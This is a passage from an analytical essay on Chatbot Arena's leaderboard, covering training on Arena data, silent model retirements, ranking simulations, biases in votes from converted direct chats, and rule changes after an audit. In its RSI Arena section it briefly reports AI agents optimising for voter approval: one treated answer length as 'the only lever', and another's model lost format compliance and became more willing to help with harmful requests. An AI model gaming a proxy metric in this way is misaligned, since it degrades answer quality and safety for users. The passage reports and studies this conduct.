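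A high correlation across many models doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for a model trained in an unusual way, though. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlpacaEval, another set of chat questions with a machine judge. AlpacaEval's rankings have a 98% correlation with Arena's, yet its judge rated some models higher than Arena's human voters did. These models, which included a version of Google's small Gemma 2, had been through preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers). Reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, also overrated them and sometimes put that Gemma ahead of much stronger models. GPT-4o could have similarly overrated Cohere's fine-tuned models, so the 204 points may not fully carry over to Arena.

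The amended audit's summary of the experiment attributes the 112% to Arena-Hard and adds that the data brought "limited benefits for other tasks of interest". The abstract still refers to gains "on the arena distribution", which most readers would take to mean Arena itself. At NeurIPS later that year, Singh and colleagues dropped the percentage from their slides and reported higher win rates on "Arena-Hard-Auto", the test's full name. They kept the broader claim that having more data "enables overfitting to the Arena".

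There is good evidence that a small model can learn a great deal from Arena conversations. According to the audit, the experiment probably underestimates the effect, because some proprietary developers may train on five to ten times as much Arena data as Cohere used. For the largest companies, the experiment seems more likely to overestimate it. OpenAI and Google get far more conversations from their own popular chatbots than from Arena. Their models already answer everyday questions well, so the first 50,000 Arena examples would probably be worth much less to them than to a 7-billion-parameter model with little chat data.

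If so, the data is worth most to the providers who get the least of it. A university group has no chatbot with millions of users, so a few tens of thousands of fresh conversations with votes could change its model considerably. This is a stronger reason to object to unequal access than the idea that Arena data keeps OpenAI and Google on top. Large companies may still gain questions from Arena's voters and comparisons with rivals' answers, which their own services don't provide. The experiment doesn't measure how much these are worth.

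### Training on votes

A newer experiment, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave votes to developers, but the developers were AI agents and the voting took place on a separate site modelled on Arena. In autumn 2026, ten agents fine-tuned copies of the same Nvidia base model, and people compared the results online and at a conference on language models. Each agent then received between 213 and 276 of its own model's battles, including both answers and the vote but not the opponent's name. Arena gives providers a similar but far larger sample. The agents had three more days to improve their models before a second round of voting.

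Nvidia's own fine-tuned version took part in both rounds and served as the baseline. Eight of the ten models improved relative to it, with a median gain of 28 points after a correction for length and formatting. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks, and the two changes were slightly negatively correlated (−0.19). This resembles what critics of Arena fear, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the count of eight in ten makes it seem.

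The first problem is that the other ten models were measured against Nvidia's version, whose own rating was imprecise. The ratings used 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, spread over 11 models. If Nvidia's version received an average number of votes, its rating had a standard error of about 29 points in the first round and 25 in the second, so the change between rounds had a standard error of nearly 40 points. An error in that rating shifts all ten models in the same direction, so a rating that was too low by chance in the second round could have produced most of the median gain. The agents also had extra time and computing power, and no comparison agent continued without the votes. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not isolate the effect of the feedback.

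One gain was too large to attribute to the way it was measured. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 points behind Nvidia's version to 35 behind. The length of its typical answer rose from 61 tokens to 508 (a token is a word or part of one). Voters had presumably found the short answers unhelpful, and the agent corrected an obvious fault that a large company would have learned about from its own customers.

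Other changes were less welcome. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its model to write more. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but did worse on benchmarks, mostly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. It also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Models could gain votes without writing more, since the one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. Still, a few hundred votes were enough to lead some agents towards what voters reward. Meta's experimental Maverick similarly gave longer, chattier answers than the version Meta released.

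Developers can also learn from Arena without seeing any conversations. Zhu and colleagues used only the published scores of Gemma, which reward models had overrated, and GPT-4o mini. They calculated from these scores how often each model should beat the other, adjusted a reward model's scores to match those rates, and trained it further on the corrected comparisons. Across five reward models, the average score on a standard test rose by 0.74 points, and the largest gain on its chat questions was 5.2 points. The one reward model that had hardly overrated Gemma did not improve. These gains are modest, but the Arena scores are free and every provider can use them.

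None of this work shows how much Arena data adds to the Arena score of a leading model. A large provider could find out by fine-tuning the same model with and without Arena conversations and entering both versions as private variants. With 3,000 votes for each version, the provider could usually detect any gain of 25 points or more.

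## Retiring models: who is removed and what it does to the scores

Once a model stops appearing in battles, its provider gets no more conversations or votes from it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had largely stopped appearing, averaging ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired, and the researchers call the unannounced retirements "silent". LMArena did not dispute these counts in its reply, and it promised to mark retired models.

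Singh and colleagues suggest that new models and private variants may have crowded out older models because they had high sampling weights. Crowding alone probably can't explain so little traffic. If all 243 public models had shared the site with 40 new ones under the May 2025 weights, an ordinary model would still have appeared in about 17 battles a day, assuming 4,000 daily battles in total. It is unclear whether the audit's limit of ten is a daily average, but if it covers a longer period, the traffic was even lower. Arena had probably cut the older models' weights or removed them from battles.

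### Who was retired

According to the audit's main text, 80% of proprietary models had been retired, either officially or silently, compared with 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. An appendix separates official from silent retirements, and readers can estimate the number of models by combining the percentages.

| Licence group | Models | Still active | Officially retired | Silently retired |
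|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 120 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Open-weight | 82 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| Open-source | 41 | 5 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 243 | 38 | 38 | 167 |

The audit describes all 205 models as silently retired, but that total seems to include 38 official retirements, which leaves 167. Its statement that 64% of the silently retired models were open fits a total of 167 but not 205. The main text also seems to have swapped the rates for the two open groups, since no whole number of models out of 41 makes 89%. The percentages fit 120 proprietary and 82 open-weight models, each one away from the audit's usual 119 and 83. These slips hardly affect the argument.

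Proprietary and open models differed much more in how often Arena announced their retirement than in how often it retired them. Arena had officially listed 36 of the 96 retired proprietary models as retired, but only 2 of the 109 retired open ones.

The difference in retirement rates is harder to interpret. About 20% of proprietary models were still active, compared with 11% of open ones. If Arena had picked the 205 models to retire at random, a gap at least this large would have arisen somewhat less than 10% of the time. But Arena deliberately favoured keeping high-scoring models, and the comparison does not adjust for score. If, say, eight of the top ten models were proprietary, leaving out the top ten would reduce the active shares to 14% and 10%, roughly halving the gap.

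Age may explain some of the rest. The board included many open models from 2023, such as Vicuna-13B, that few visitors would have missed by 2025. But the official list may consist mostly of models Arena could not have kept because their providers had shut them down. Excluding the officially retired models, Arena had silently retired 71% of proprietary models and 88% of open ones, a wider gap than before. A fair test would compare models of similar age and score, using the old public leaderboard tables on Hugging Face. Until someone does that, the rates are a reason to suspect unequal treatment but don't establish it.

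### A rule nobody could check

LMArena's policy of 27 May 2025 still included the retirement rule that Singh and colleagues criticized. The rule allowed LMArena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were "two more recent models in the same series" and/or if more than three providers offered models that were "cheaper or same price and strictly better".

If a university group has only one model, there are no newer models in its series, so Arena can never retire it under this rule if both conditions must hold. If either condition is enough, Arena can retire it when there are four better models at the same price. Most readers would take "and/or" to mean that either is enough, but an outsider still couldn't tell which condition Arena had applied to a particular model.

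The price condition is even harder to apply, because an open-weight model has no single price. Anyone can download it for free, and companies that host it charge different amounts. If Arena counted the price as zero, no paid service could be "cheaper or same price". If it used a hosting company's price, a cheap proprietary service could displace the model, but that might change when the host changed its rates. Singh and colleagues add that many models were free to use on Arena anyway.

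"Strictly better" apparently included a lead of one point, although a score based on 3,000 votes has a margin of error of about 12 points. The policy also didn't define "series", so it was unclear whether a small and a large model from the same family belonged to the same one. Finally, the rule stated only that models "may" be retired, so even exact definitions would not have explained why Arena retired one eligible model and kept another.

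### When the questions change

Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task to show how retirement could distort the scores. The table gives the first model's expected share of wins in each pairing, counting a tie as half a win.

| Pairing | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
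| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

The first 1,000 battles come mostly from Task 1, and the next 1,000 shift towards Task 2. All four models (A, B, C and D) take part throughout in one version, while D leaves after the first 1,000 battles in the other. D's departure lowers the ranks of A and D and raises those of B and C.

The reason is clearest if the first half is entirely Task 1, the second half entirely Task 2, and all available pairs meet equally often. With all four models present, A wins 57.5% of its battles, B 55.8%, D 45% and C 41.7%, so the Bradley-Terry order is A, B, D, C, with A about 9 points ahead of B and D about 18 ahead of C.

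If D is removed halfway, its score depends only on Task 1, where it wins just 27% of its battles. B and C also miss the second half's battles against D, most of which they would have lost. The order becomes B, A, C, D. B now leads A by about 21 points, although A wins more than half of their battles over the two halves, and D is nearly 140 points behind C. Weighting the pairs equally doesn't change this order, because it can't supply the missing Task 2 battles.

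The mechanism is real, but the example is extreme because D goes from winning 10% of its battles against B to winning 80%, a swing of about 620 points on Arena's scale. Luck could also explain some of the reordering, though not D's fall, which is far too large. In a single run of 2,000 battles with no models retired, B would finish ahead of A about a quarter of the time.

Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models as the true one, which is debatable. If visitors now ask only Task 2 questions, the best order for them is A, D, B, C, which neither version produces. Keeping every model in battles makes the comparison fair over the whole history, but the score still mixes old questions with new ones.

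The audit shows that the mix of questions on Arena changed, but it doesn't measure how much this moved any retired model's score. Russian prompts grew from 1% to 15.7% of the total, so a retired model that was 100 points stronger in Russian than in other languages would be rated about 15 points lower than under the newer mix. Probably few models are that uneven, but several such changes could add up.

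Voters may also have become stricter, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues from 1.8 million battles. Higher standards don't necessarily change the ranking, since voters apply them to both answers in a battle. A retired model's score would become outdated only if voters also came to value different qualities.

The most direct test of old scores is to bring retired models back, as LMSYS did with the March version of GPT-4, which continued to do well. Arena could do the same with 20 retired models, collecting 3,000 votes for each. This would take 60,000 battles, or about 15 days of traffic at 4,000 a day, and would show whether old scores typically drift by 5 points or 50.

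### When the battles no longer connect

The second simulation tests how the ranking changes when some pairs of models never meet. Seven models have known strengths of 1450, 1390, 1250, 1200, 1150, 1101 and 1000. Singh and colleagues first simulated 2,000 battles in which any two models could meet, and the fitted ranking matched the true order. They then simulated another 2,000 in which only certain pairs could meet. The top three models kept their places, but the other four did not all finish in the right order.

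They describe the second set of battles as both "sparse" and "disconnected", but these are different problems. Sparse comparisons make a ranking uncertain. For example, if an older and a newer group of models each have thousands of internal battles but only 100 battles against each other, the scores within each group can be precise, but the gap between the groups has a standard error of about 35 points. More battles between the groups would reduce that error. If the groups are disconnected, meaning they never meet, software may still print a ranking, but the relative position of the two groups depends on the software's settings.

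The mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957 exactly when a Bradley-Terry fit has a unique finite answer. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes his condition using a graph in which an arrow runs from each model to every model it has beaten at least once. The condition is that you can get from any model to any other by following the arrows.

Battles between all the groups are therefore not enough, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. If the newer models won them all, no arrows would lead back from the older ones. On Arena, a single tie between the groups would solve this, because a tie counts as half a win for each side. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes another remedy, a small adjustment to the table of wins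 that always produces a unique answer, though the size of an otherwise unknown gap would then depend on the adjustment.

Singh and colleagues wrote that Arena's graph "can potentially become disconnected", and their NeurIPS slides still described fragmentation as a possibility. They did not find that the real graph had split, and no later study appears to have found a split either. A split is unlikely as long as Arena keeps old votes in the fit, because retiring a model stops its new battles but doesn't erase its old ones. Each new model is compared with models already on the site, which have been compared with earlier ones. The graph would split only if Arena replaced nearly all its models at once.

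Retirement does less harm if each model's strength is fixed. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, proved a limit on the largest error in any model's fitted strength. Leaving aside factors for the number of models and the spread of their strengths, the limit is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ measures how well the battles link the models. λ is zero if the models form separate groups with no battles between them, and extra battles among the same models never reduce it. The result holds even if someone uses early results to choose further battles that mislead the ranking. So if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the links are strong, Arena can use early scores to decide which models continue without undermining the method.

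Real votes depart somewhat from that model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores implied. If that factor applies to the gap in points, a newer version rated 50 points above an older one would win about 60% of their battles instead of the expected 57%. Retiring the older version removes those extra wins, but if such battles were 5% of the newer version's total, its score would fall by less than one point.

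Deleting a model's old votes can have a much larger effect. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed whole models from Arena votes and other datasets, and found that removing influential models could broadly reorder the rankings. They connect this result to retirement, but ordinary retirement keeps the old votes. The result would be more relevant to a separate rule in the May 2025 policy, which let Arena take models off the leaderboard a month after they became unavailable. The policy didn't specify whether their votes would also be deleted.

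### Retiring the bottom 30%

Singh and colleagues propose a simpler rule. Once the scores have settled, Arena would retire the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each licence group, along with any that are no longer available. Outsiders could check whether Arena followed the rule from the public scores, without knowing prices or deciding what counts as a series.

Applied once to the 243 models, the rule would retire about 73 and keep 170, compared with the 38 that were active in spring 2025. If 4,000 battles a day were shared equally, each of the 170 would appear in about 47, and a new model would need two months to reach 3,000 votes, compared with two weeks if there were only 38 models. Arena would therefore have to keep favouring new models or repeat the cut. After five cuts, only 17% of the original models would remain, close to the share that survived Arena's own policy. The proposal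 doesn't say how often to make the cuts, although the schedule would matter as much as the percentage.

Equal percentages would also keep some weaker models in place of stronger ones. If the proprietary group scored higher overall, Arena might retire a proprietary model scoring 1250 while keeping an open-source model scoring 1150. Researchers who want to follow open models might welcome that, but visitors would see worse answers. The separate open-weight group would protect Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, while a start-up that sells its only model as a service would have to compete with OpenAI.

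The rule would not even prevent the distortion in the audit's first simulation. After the Task 1 phase, D has the lowest score of the four models. If all four belonged to the same licence group, a 30% cut would retire only D. Any rule based on current scores can remove a model just before the questions shift towards ones it answers better.

Arena could limit this problem by reserving a few battles for retired models that are still available. If 5% of 4,000 daily battles included one of the 205, each model would collect about 350 votes a year. Each score would then have a margin of error of roughly 36 points, which is too wide to rank closely matched models but narrow enough to detect a large change like D's.

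## When users' favourite models shape the votes: direct chats turned into battles

Arena's visitors can also pick a named model and chat with it. These direct chats did not affect the ranking until 12 May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from some of them. The change brings in many more votes, but it also means that which models people already use can influence the scores.

### How a chat becomes a battle

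Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. A help page from Arena (2026) shows that a trial was already running in late February. Someone who has been talking to Claude, for example, sees two answers from unnamed models, neither of which is necessarily a Claude model. The user votes or skips, then returns to the direct chat. In May, Arena announced that over the following month it would add the votes collected since March, so older scores could shift slightly.

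Arena has not published how many votes come from converted chats, but the number could be large. Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to a late-2025 interview with Arena's chief executive, reports tens of millions of conversations a month. If only 5 million of those were direct chats, converting 10% would produce half a million battles a month, though many users would skip the vote. Some users may not expect a vote, since direct mode still had none according to the September 2026 copy of Arena's FAQ.

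In the new votes, the two models see the earlier conversation, and the requests tend to be longer and harder than in the old ones, with more coding and more detailed instructions. This is arguably closer to how people use these models at work than a single question typed to test two chatbots.

Arena also discards skipped votes, so every converted vote that counts has a winner. This can widen the gaps between models. Suppose model A wins 54% of its ordinary battles against model B, loses 26% and ties 20%. With ties counted as half a win, A scores 64% and leads by 100 rating points. If the users who would have declared a tie skip instead, A wins 54 of every 80 counted votes, which implies a lead of 127 points. The wider gaps help strong models and hurt weak ones, regardless of who developed them.

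### Two biases and two extra terms

Arena found two biases in the converted votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns of the chat. Arena did not explain either bias. People who never asked for a comparison may click the first acceptable answer to get back to their chat, which would favour the one on the left. The second bias could arise because users prefer a familiar style, or because models are better at continuing a conversation that another model from the same organization began.

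To correct for the biases, Arena added two terms to the Bradley-Terry fit, called "is_direct_battle" and "same_org_indicator". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used the same technique to correct for style. Arena's announcement describes the new terms without giving a formula. In the same form, with A on the left and the style terms left out, it would be

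P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A) − u·d − v·m) / 400))

Here u is the advantage of the left-hand answer in points, v is the same-organization advantage, and d is 1 in a converted battle and 0 in an ordinary one. The value of m is 1 if only A shares an organization with the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. In an ordinary battle, d and m are both 0, which gives the usual formula.

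Suppose, for illustration, that u is 20 points and v is 40. If two equally strong models meet and the one on the left matches the earlier turns, it has a 60-point advantage and wins 58.5% of the time. If the matching model is on the right, the two biases partly cancel and it wins 52.9% of the time.

The left-hand bias should hardly affect the ranking if Arena assigns sides at random, because each model then benefits equally often, but it does shrink the measured gaps a little. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much they shrink for AI judges that compare pairs of answers. If D is the share of votes for the first of two equally good answers minus the share for the second, ignoring position multiplies small gaps by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so only 36% of the gap remains. With the assumed 20-point bias, D is under 0.06,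 and a 100-point gap would shrink by less than half a point. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-analysis agents by human votes, also includes a position term in its fit.

### How popularity could become score

Randomizing which side each model appears on doesn't cancel the same-organization bias, because users don't choose which models to chat with at random. Suppose that provider X's models write the earlier turns in half of all direct chats and provider Y's in a tenth, and that each provider has one of two equally strong models. The table shows 1,000 converted battles between these two models, still assuming a same-organization advantage of 40 points and with the left-hand bias cancelled out.

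| Organization behind the earlier turns | Battles | Expected wins for X's model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | 279 | 55.7% |
| Y | 100 | 44 | 44.3% |
| Another | 400 | 200 | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 523 | 52.3% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses only the last row and puts X's model 16 points ahead. If we also assume that converted battles supply 30% of all votes between the two models, the lead across all those votes is about 5 points. X gains these points because more people chat with its models, although its model is no better than Y's. A gain of that size can move a model up a place or more near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close.

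The corrected fit can use the separate rows. The true lead plus the advantage is 40 points in the first row, and the lead minus the advantage is −40 in the second. The only solution is a lead of zero and an advantage of 40, which also fits the third row, so the correction removes the whole error in this example.

Even without a correction, this effect would be too weak to reinforce itself through users' choices alone. Under the same assumptions, each extra percentage point of direct chats that X gains adds about 0.12 points to its model's score. The lead would keep growing only if each one-point rise in score brought X about eight more percentage points of all direct chats, but few users would switch models over a one-point difference.

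A router that chooses models from scores might react to them more strongly than users do. In May 2026, a week before the new votes began to count, Arena's *Multimodal Max* (2026) announced that Max would become the default in direct chat. Max is a router that picks the model for each request, and Arena built it on more than 5 million community votes. If such a router always chose the model with the highest score, a lead of one point could give that model most of the default traffic. Max also takes speed into account, so it presumably doesn't follow the leaderboard this closely. Still, Arena, rather than the user, may now be choosing many of the "favourite" models that answer the earlier turns.

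### When the correction could fail

The correction needs battles that separate a model's strength from its same-organization advantage. If every battle between X and Y followed a chat with X, the data would contain only the first row of the table. A 40-point lead in strength with no same-organization advantage would then fit the data as well as equal strength with a 40-point advantage. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for AI judges that may favour models from their own family. When all the judges and candidates come from two families, changes in the candidates' scores can exactly offset changes in the family effects. Adding judges from a third family can separate the two, which more votes of the same kind can't do.

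Arena probably avoids this extreme case. Chats that began with a third organization's model serve the same purpose as the outside judges, and ordinary battles have no earlier turns from a chosen model. But if few people chat with a provider's models, those models will rarely appear in battles where the earlier turns came from the same provider, so the fit has to rely on the assumption that this provider's advantage is the same as everyone else's.

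That assumption may be wrong. Suppose the advantage is really 60 points for X, whose users are loyal, and 20 for Y. Without a correction, X's model would lead by about 8 points over all the votes. A single shared term would reduce that lead to about 2 points, which is still worth doing, but the remaining error would favour the popular provider. A separate term for each provider would remove that error, but the estimates would be very imprecise for small providers.

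The term could also remove points that a model has earned. Programmers may choose Claude because it is better at their kind of work, and then bring that work into the converted battles. Claude models would then win more often after Claude chats partly because they suit the task, but the fit would count this as bias. The correction for style has a similar weakness, as Li and colleagues acknowledged.

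Arena could test for this by converting some direct chats at the first message, before any model has answered. The user would already have chosen a model, but there would be no earlier turns to give an advantage to models from the same organization. If those models still won more often than usual, the likely cause would be the users' tasks or tastes. If they didn't, the advantage in chats converted later would probably come from the earlier turns.

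When the earlier turns came from Max, the matching organization should be the maker of the model Max selected. If Arena's records listed Max itself instead, m would be zero and the bias would remain. Arena doesn't explain in its announcement how it labels these chats, or chats in which the user switched models. It lists the text, vision, search and document boards as corrected, but doesn't say whether converted votes count on any others.

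The announcement doesn't give the size of either bias, and Arena had not added it to the changelog by late October 2026. Li and colleagues did report the coefficients for their style terms, so Arena has a precedent for publishing such numbers. Outsiders can't easily estimate the biases themselves. LMArena's open-source ranking software accepts extra terms of this kind, but the full conversations LMArena released in July 2025 predate the converted chats. To estimate v, a researcher would need to know which votes came from direct chats and which model wrote the earlier turns. Until Arena publishes the coefficient or that data, outsiders can't tell whether the correction moves scores by half a point or by 20 points.

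### Nano-banana and the crowds it drew

A model can also become popular before users can choose it by name. In early August 2025, Google entered an unreleased image model on Arena as "nano-banana". According to *How Nano Banana got its name* (Marini, 2026), a product manager made up the codename from two of her nicknames. The model impressed users by keeping people recognizable when it edited photos, and its silly name helped it spread on social media. After a few weeks of speculation, Google hinted that the model was its own. Arena listed it on 26 August under its official name, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

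Nano-banana attracted over 5 million votes during testing, including more than 2.5 million for "this model alone", according to LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?*. The main board had taken two years to collect its first 3 million votes. People who wanted to try nano-banana had to keep starting battles until it appeared. The announcement doesn't give nano-banana's share of the site's total traffic.

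The same announcement reports a 171-point lead, the largest in Arena's history, which means winning about 73% of battles against the second-placed model. Extra votes alone don't raise a score, so the publicity is not evidence that this one was too high. A lead that large would have been beyond doubt after 3,000 votes, so the other 2.5 million made almost no difference to the model's rank.

Publicity could have raised nano-banana's score if fans recognized its images and voted for them. The battles were anonymous, but an edited photo in which the person still looked right might have revealed which model made it. LMArena could check this by comparing the model's win rate in its first few days with its win rate after it became famous. A rise would suggest that fame had helped, although users' requests may also have changed.

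Because Google ran the model itself, it would also have received the requests from at least 2.5 million battles. By Singh and colleagues' estimate, that is about twice as many as all of Google's public models had answered in Arena's first two years. These requests were for images, so they would have done little to improve a text model, but they showed what people wanted from an image editor just before Google launched one.

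The test also gave Google weeks of free publicity. According to Latent Space's notes, the "Nano Banana moment" changed Google's market share overnight and moved billions of dollars in stock value. The notes include no figures separating the effect of the Arena test from that of the launch, when Google made the model available everywhere on the same day. Any provider can enter a model under a funny codename, but the attention lasts only if people like the results. A large company can also turn that attention into customers more quickly than a university group can.

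The crowd also affected boards where nano-banana wasn't competing. On 2 September 2025, Arena reported that some prompts in its vision data asked for new images even though image output was switched off. The vision board ranks models that give written answers to questions about pictures, so neither model in such a battle could do what the user wanted. Arena began using a language model to find these battles and exclude them from the vision scores, and it extended the filter to the text board six days later.

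Arena didn't say how many votes it removed or how much any score changed. If a tenth of the votes had come from requests for images and voters had chosen essentially at random, a true lead of 100 points would have appeared as about 90. This error would narrow the gaps between all the models' scores without favouring Google, unless voters preferred the way one company's models explained that they couldn't draw.

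## How Arena's rules changed after the audit

Singh and colleagues sent Arena their recommendations before publishing the audit. In the paper, they made five demands of Arena, which were to publish the score of every model it tests, limit private variants, remove the same share of models from each licence group, sample models fairly and list the models it removes. Arena replied that some of the recommendations were "quite constructive". It issued new rules on 27 May 2025, about a month after the audit, and had rewritten them by April 2026 and again by October. So far it has fully met only the demand to list removed models.

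Arena did not answer the demands one by one, so "refused" in this table means its rules still allow the practice the audit wanted to end.

| Demand | May 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score, with no retraction | Refused: only the provider sees it | Refused | Refused |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Refused: capacity is the only limit | Refused, but at least 20% of battles are between public models | Refused, with the same 20% |
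| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Refused: age, price and score decide | Refused: no fixed criteria | Refused: no fixed criteria |
| Sample fairly, favouring pairs with uncertain results | Refused: new and top-ten models get extra battles | Partly adopted: "typically uniform", with adjustments | Partly adopted: same wording, fewer details |
| List the models that Arena removes | Adopted, from 15 June 2025 | Adopted | Adopted |

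The list of retired models is an improvement, since the audit found that Arena had been retiring models silently. But Singh and colleagues also wanted the list to include models that Arena no longer samples regularly. Arena commits only to listing models "retired from battle mode", so it could still cut a model's sampling weight almost to zero without listing it.

Arena's criteria for retiring models have become vaguer. In May 2025, LMArena set conditions for retirement, though the audit found them impossible to check. By April 2026, Arena (2026) simply reserved "the right to deprecate models" and gave newer versions and cheaper rivals as example reasons. The sampling rules also became vaguer when Arena removed the numerical weights.

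Some of the changes made by October 2026 are easy to miss. Arena now lists only "first-party foundation models", whereas in May 2025 it also accepted labeled services that one company built on another's model. It doesn't define the term, so a university group that fine-tunes someone else's model can't be sure of qualifying. Arena had also promised in its reply to state that providers are "all allowed" to test several variants. The May 2025 and April 2026 versions of its rules did so, but the October version omits "all". That may be only a copy edit, since the rest of the sentence barely changed.

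Arena does not appear to have changed its rules since late October. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the leaderboard for 16 to 22 November by the Chinese news site IT之家, covers new models and scores but no new rules.

### From "provisional" to "preliminary"

Arena's May 2025 rules included the "provisional" label it had promised in its reply to the audit. A released model would keep the label until it had 2,000 fresh votes. But the label applied only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and by the audit's counts for the main board, only Meta had tested that many.

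According to its changelog, Arena instead introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025. The tag applies to any model that a provider tested anonymously and then released, even if it was the only variant tested, so it covers far more models than the label Arena first promised. It remains until the model has "enough fresh votes". But Arena no longer says how many votes are enough, so outsiders can't check whether it removes the tag at the same point for every provider.

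Arena applies the preliminary tag to large companies' models. The early September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in eighth place with a preliminary score of 1494, a few days after Arena listed it.

The tag doesn't show whether the provider tested two variants or 50. Arena also doesn't say that it drops the pre-release votes once it removes the tag. If it keeps them, the tag alerts readers to the luck in best-of-N selection, but that luck still affects the score.

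### What a provider can do now

Arena tests a private variant until its score settles or the provider withdraws it. It then tells the provider the result privately and takes the variant off the site. The provider may release the model, change it and test again, or abandon it. Only released models get a public score.

Arena's rules are stricter for released models. Once Arena starts testing one, the provider can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. In May 2025, a provider could ask to see the score a day early, but the later rules don't mention this option. These rules prevent a provider from retracting a model it has already committed to, but the audit's complaint was about the choice a provider makes before that point.

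Arena has also lowered the number of votes it requires. In May 2025, it tested each public model until the model had 3,000 votes, or fewer if its score was already clearly different from those of the models ranked near it. The 2026 rules require "at least 1,000; typically more" for both public and private tests. A score has a margin of error of about 22 points at 1,000 votes, compared with 12 at 3,000. If a provider tested ten identical copies of a model and Arena stopped at 1,000 votes for each, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average, compared with 10 at 3,000 votes.

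The rule that at least 20% of battles must be between public models doesn't prevent one provider from doing most of the private testing. On a board with 4,000 votes a day, up to 3,200 could still come from battles with private variants, which is enough to give a different new variant 3,000 votes every day.

Providers can also get a public score before a model's general release. Under Arena's early-release route, the model must be available by name in Arena's direct chat, and the provider must publicly promise a general release within two weeks of the score. The provider must also confirm in writing that the early and general-release versions are identical, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. Arena marks the score as preliminary until the official release. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

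This requirement addresses the main problem with Llama 4 Maverick, whose ranked version was not the one Meta released. Arena promised to update its policies after that episode, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The May 2025 rules required companies that hosted someone else's model to keep it unchanged while it was listed, but had no such explicit rule for a provider's own model. By April 2026, Arena had one, but only for early releases. A provider that tests under a codename and releases the model in the usual way doesn't have to confirm anything in writing, even though votes from before the release can count towards the public score.

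Arena could catch a mismatch as obvious as Maverick's by sending a few dozen old prompts to the released model and comparing the answers. A small change in tuning would be much harder to detect, especially in a proprietary model. A model can also behave differently if its provider changes the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. In April 2026, a provider could choose the system prompt for Arena's test of a public model. The October rules don't mention system prompts, so it is unclear whether a provider may still use a different one on Arena than its customers get.

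The penalty may also come too late, because a provider that loses its listing after two weeks has already had its launch.

### The promise to release every vote

In May 2025, LMArena promised to release "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard", with the names of the two models and the vote in each record. The promise did not cover the conversations, so LMArena could have kept it without endangering anyone's privacy. By April 2026, Arena had reduced the promise to "a fraction of the data" without giving a reason.

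LMArena's main release after the promise was the July 2025 set of about 136,000 votes from the text board. The votes came from the 100 days between 17 April and 25 July, or about 1,400 a day. The site had averaged about 4,000 a day over its first two years, so the release probably contained well under half of the votes cast in those 100 days.

Arena published a larger share of its votes before the audit. Singh and colleagues worked with about 2 million published battles, from a time when the site had about 3 million votes in total. By June 2026, it had more than 82 million votes across all its boards. Those 2 million battles and the July 2025 release together make up less than 3% of the June 2026 total, although Arena may have published smaller sets too.

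Arena has also released the Arena Leaderboard Dataset, which contains the published scores for ten leaderboards, going back to the first rankings in May 2023. Outsiders can use it to see when a model appeared and how its score changed, but not to recalculate the score.

This history could still help test the audit's main complaint. If best-of-N selection inflates scores at launch, they should fall as fresh votes arrive, and fall further for providers that test many variants. A researcher could compare each model's score at launch with its score two months later. If each change had a random error of about 8 points, the average over 50 models would have an error of about one point. But the researcher would have to guess which providers had tested the most, because Arena doesn't publish how many variants each provider tests.

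Arena's statement that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data" is therefore true only in a limited sense. In early September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 72,099 votes and a margin of error of 4 points. If Arena published a random tenth of those votes, an outsider's margin of error would be about 13 points. The outsider could detect an error of 30 points but not one of 5, which can be worth several places near the top.

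To check the rankings, outsiders would also need to know which votes Arena had removed. In its policy, LMSYS (2024) promised to publish how it identified anomalous users so that others could reproduce its analysis. When LMArena later released its ranking software, it separated score calculation from data handling to make experiments with the ranking faster. According to the changelog, removing repeated prompts alone eliminated about 10% of votes in July 2025. An outsider who had all the remaining votes could check Arena's calculations, but not whether it had removed the right votes.

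### Why Arena rescored Claude Fable 5

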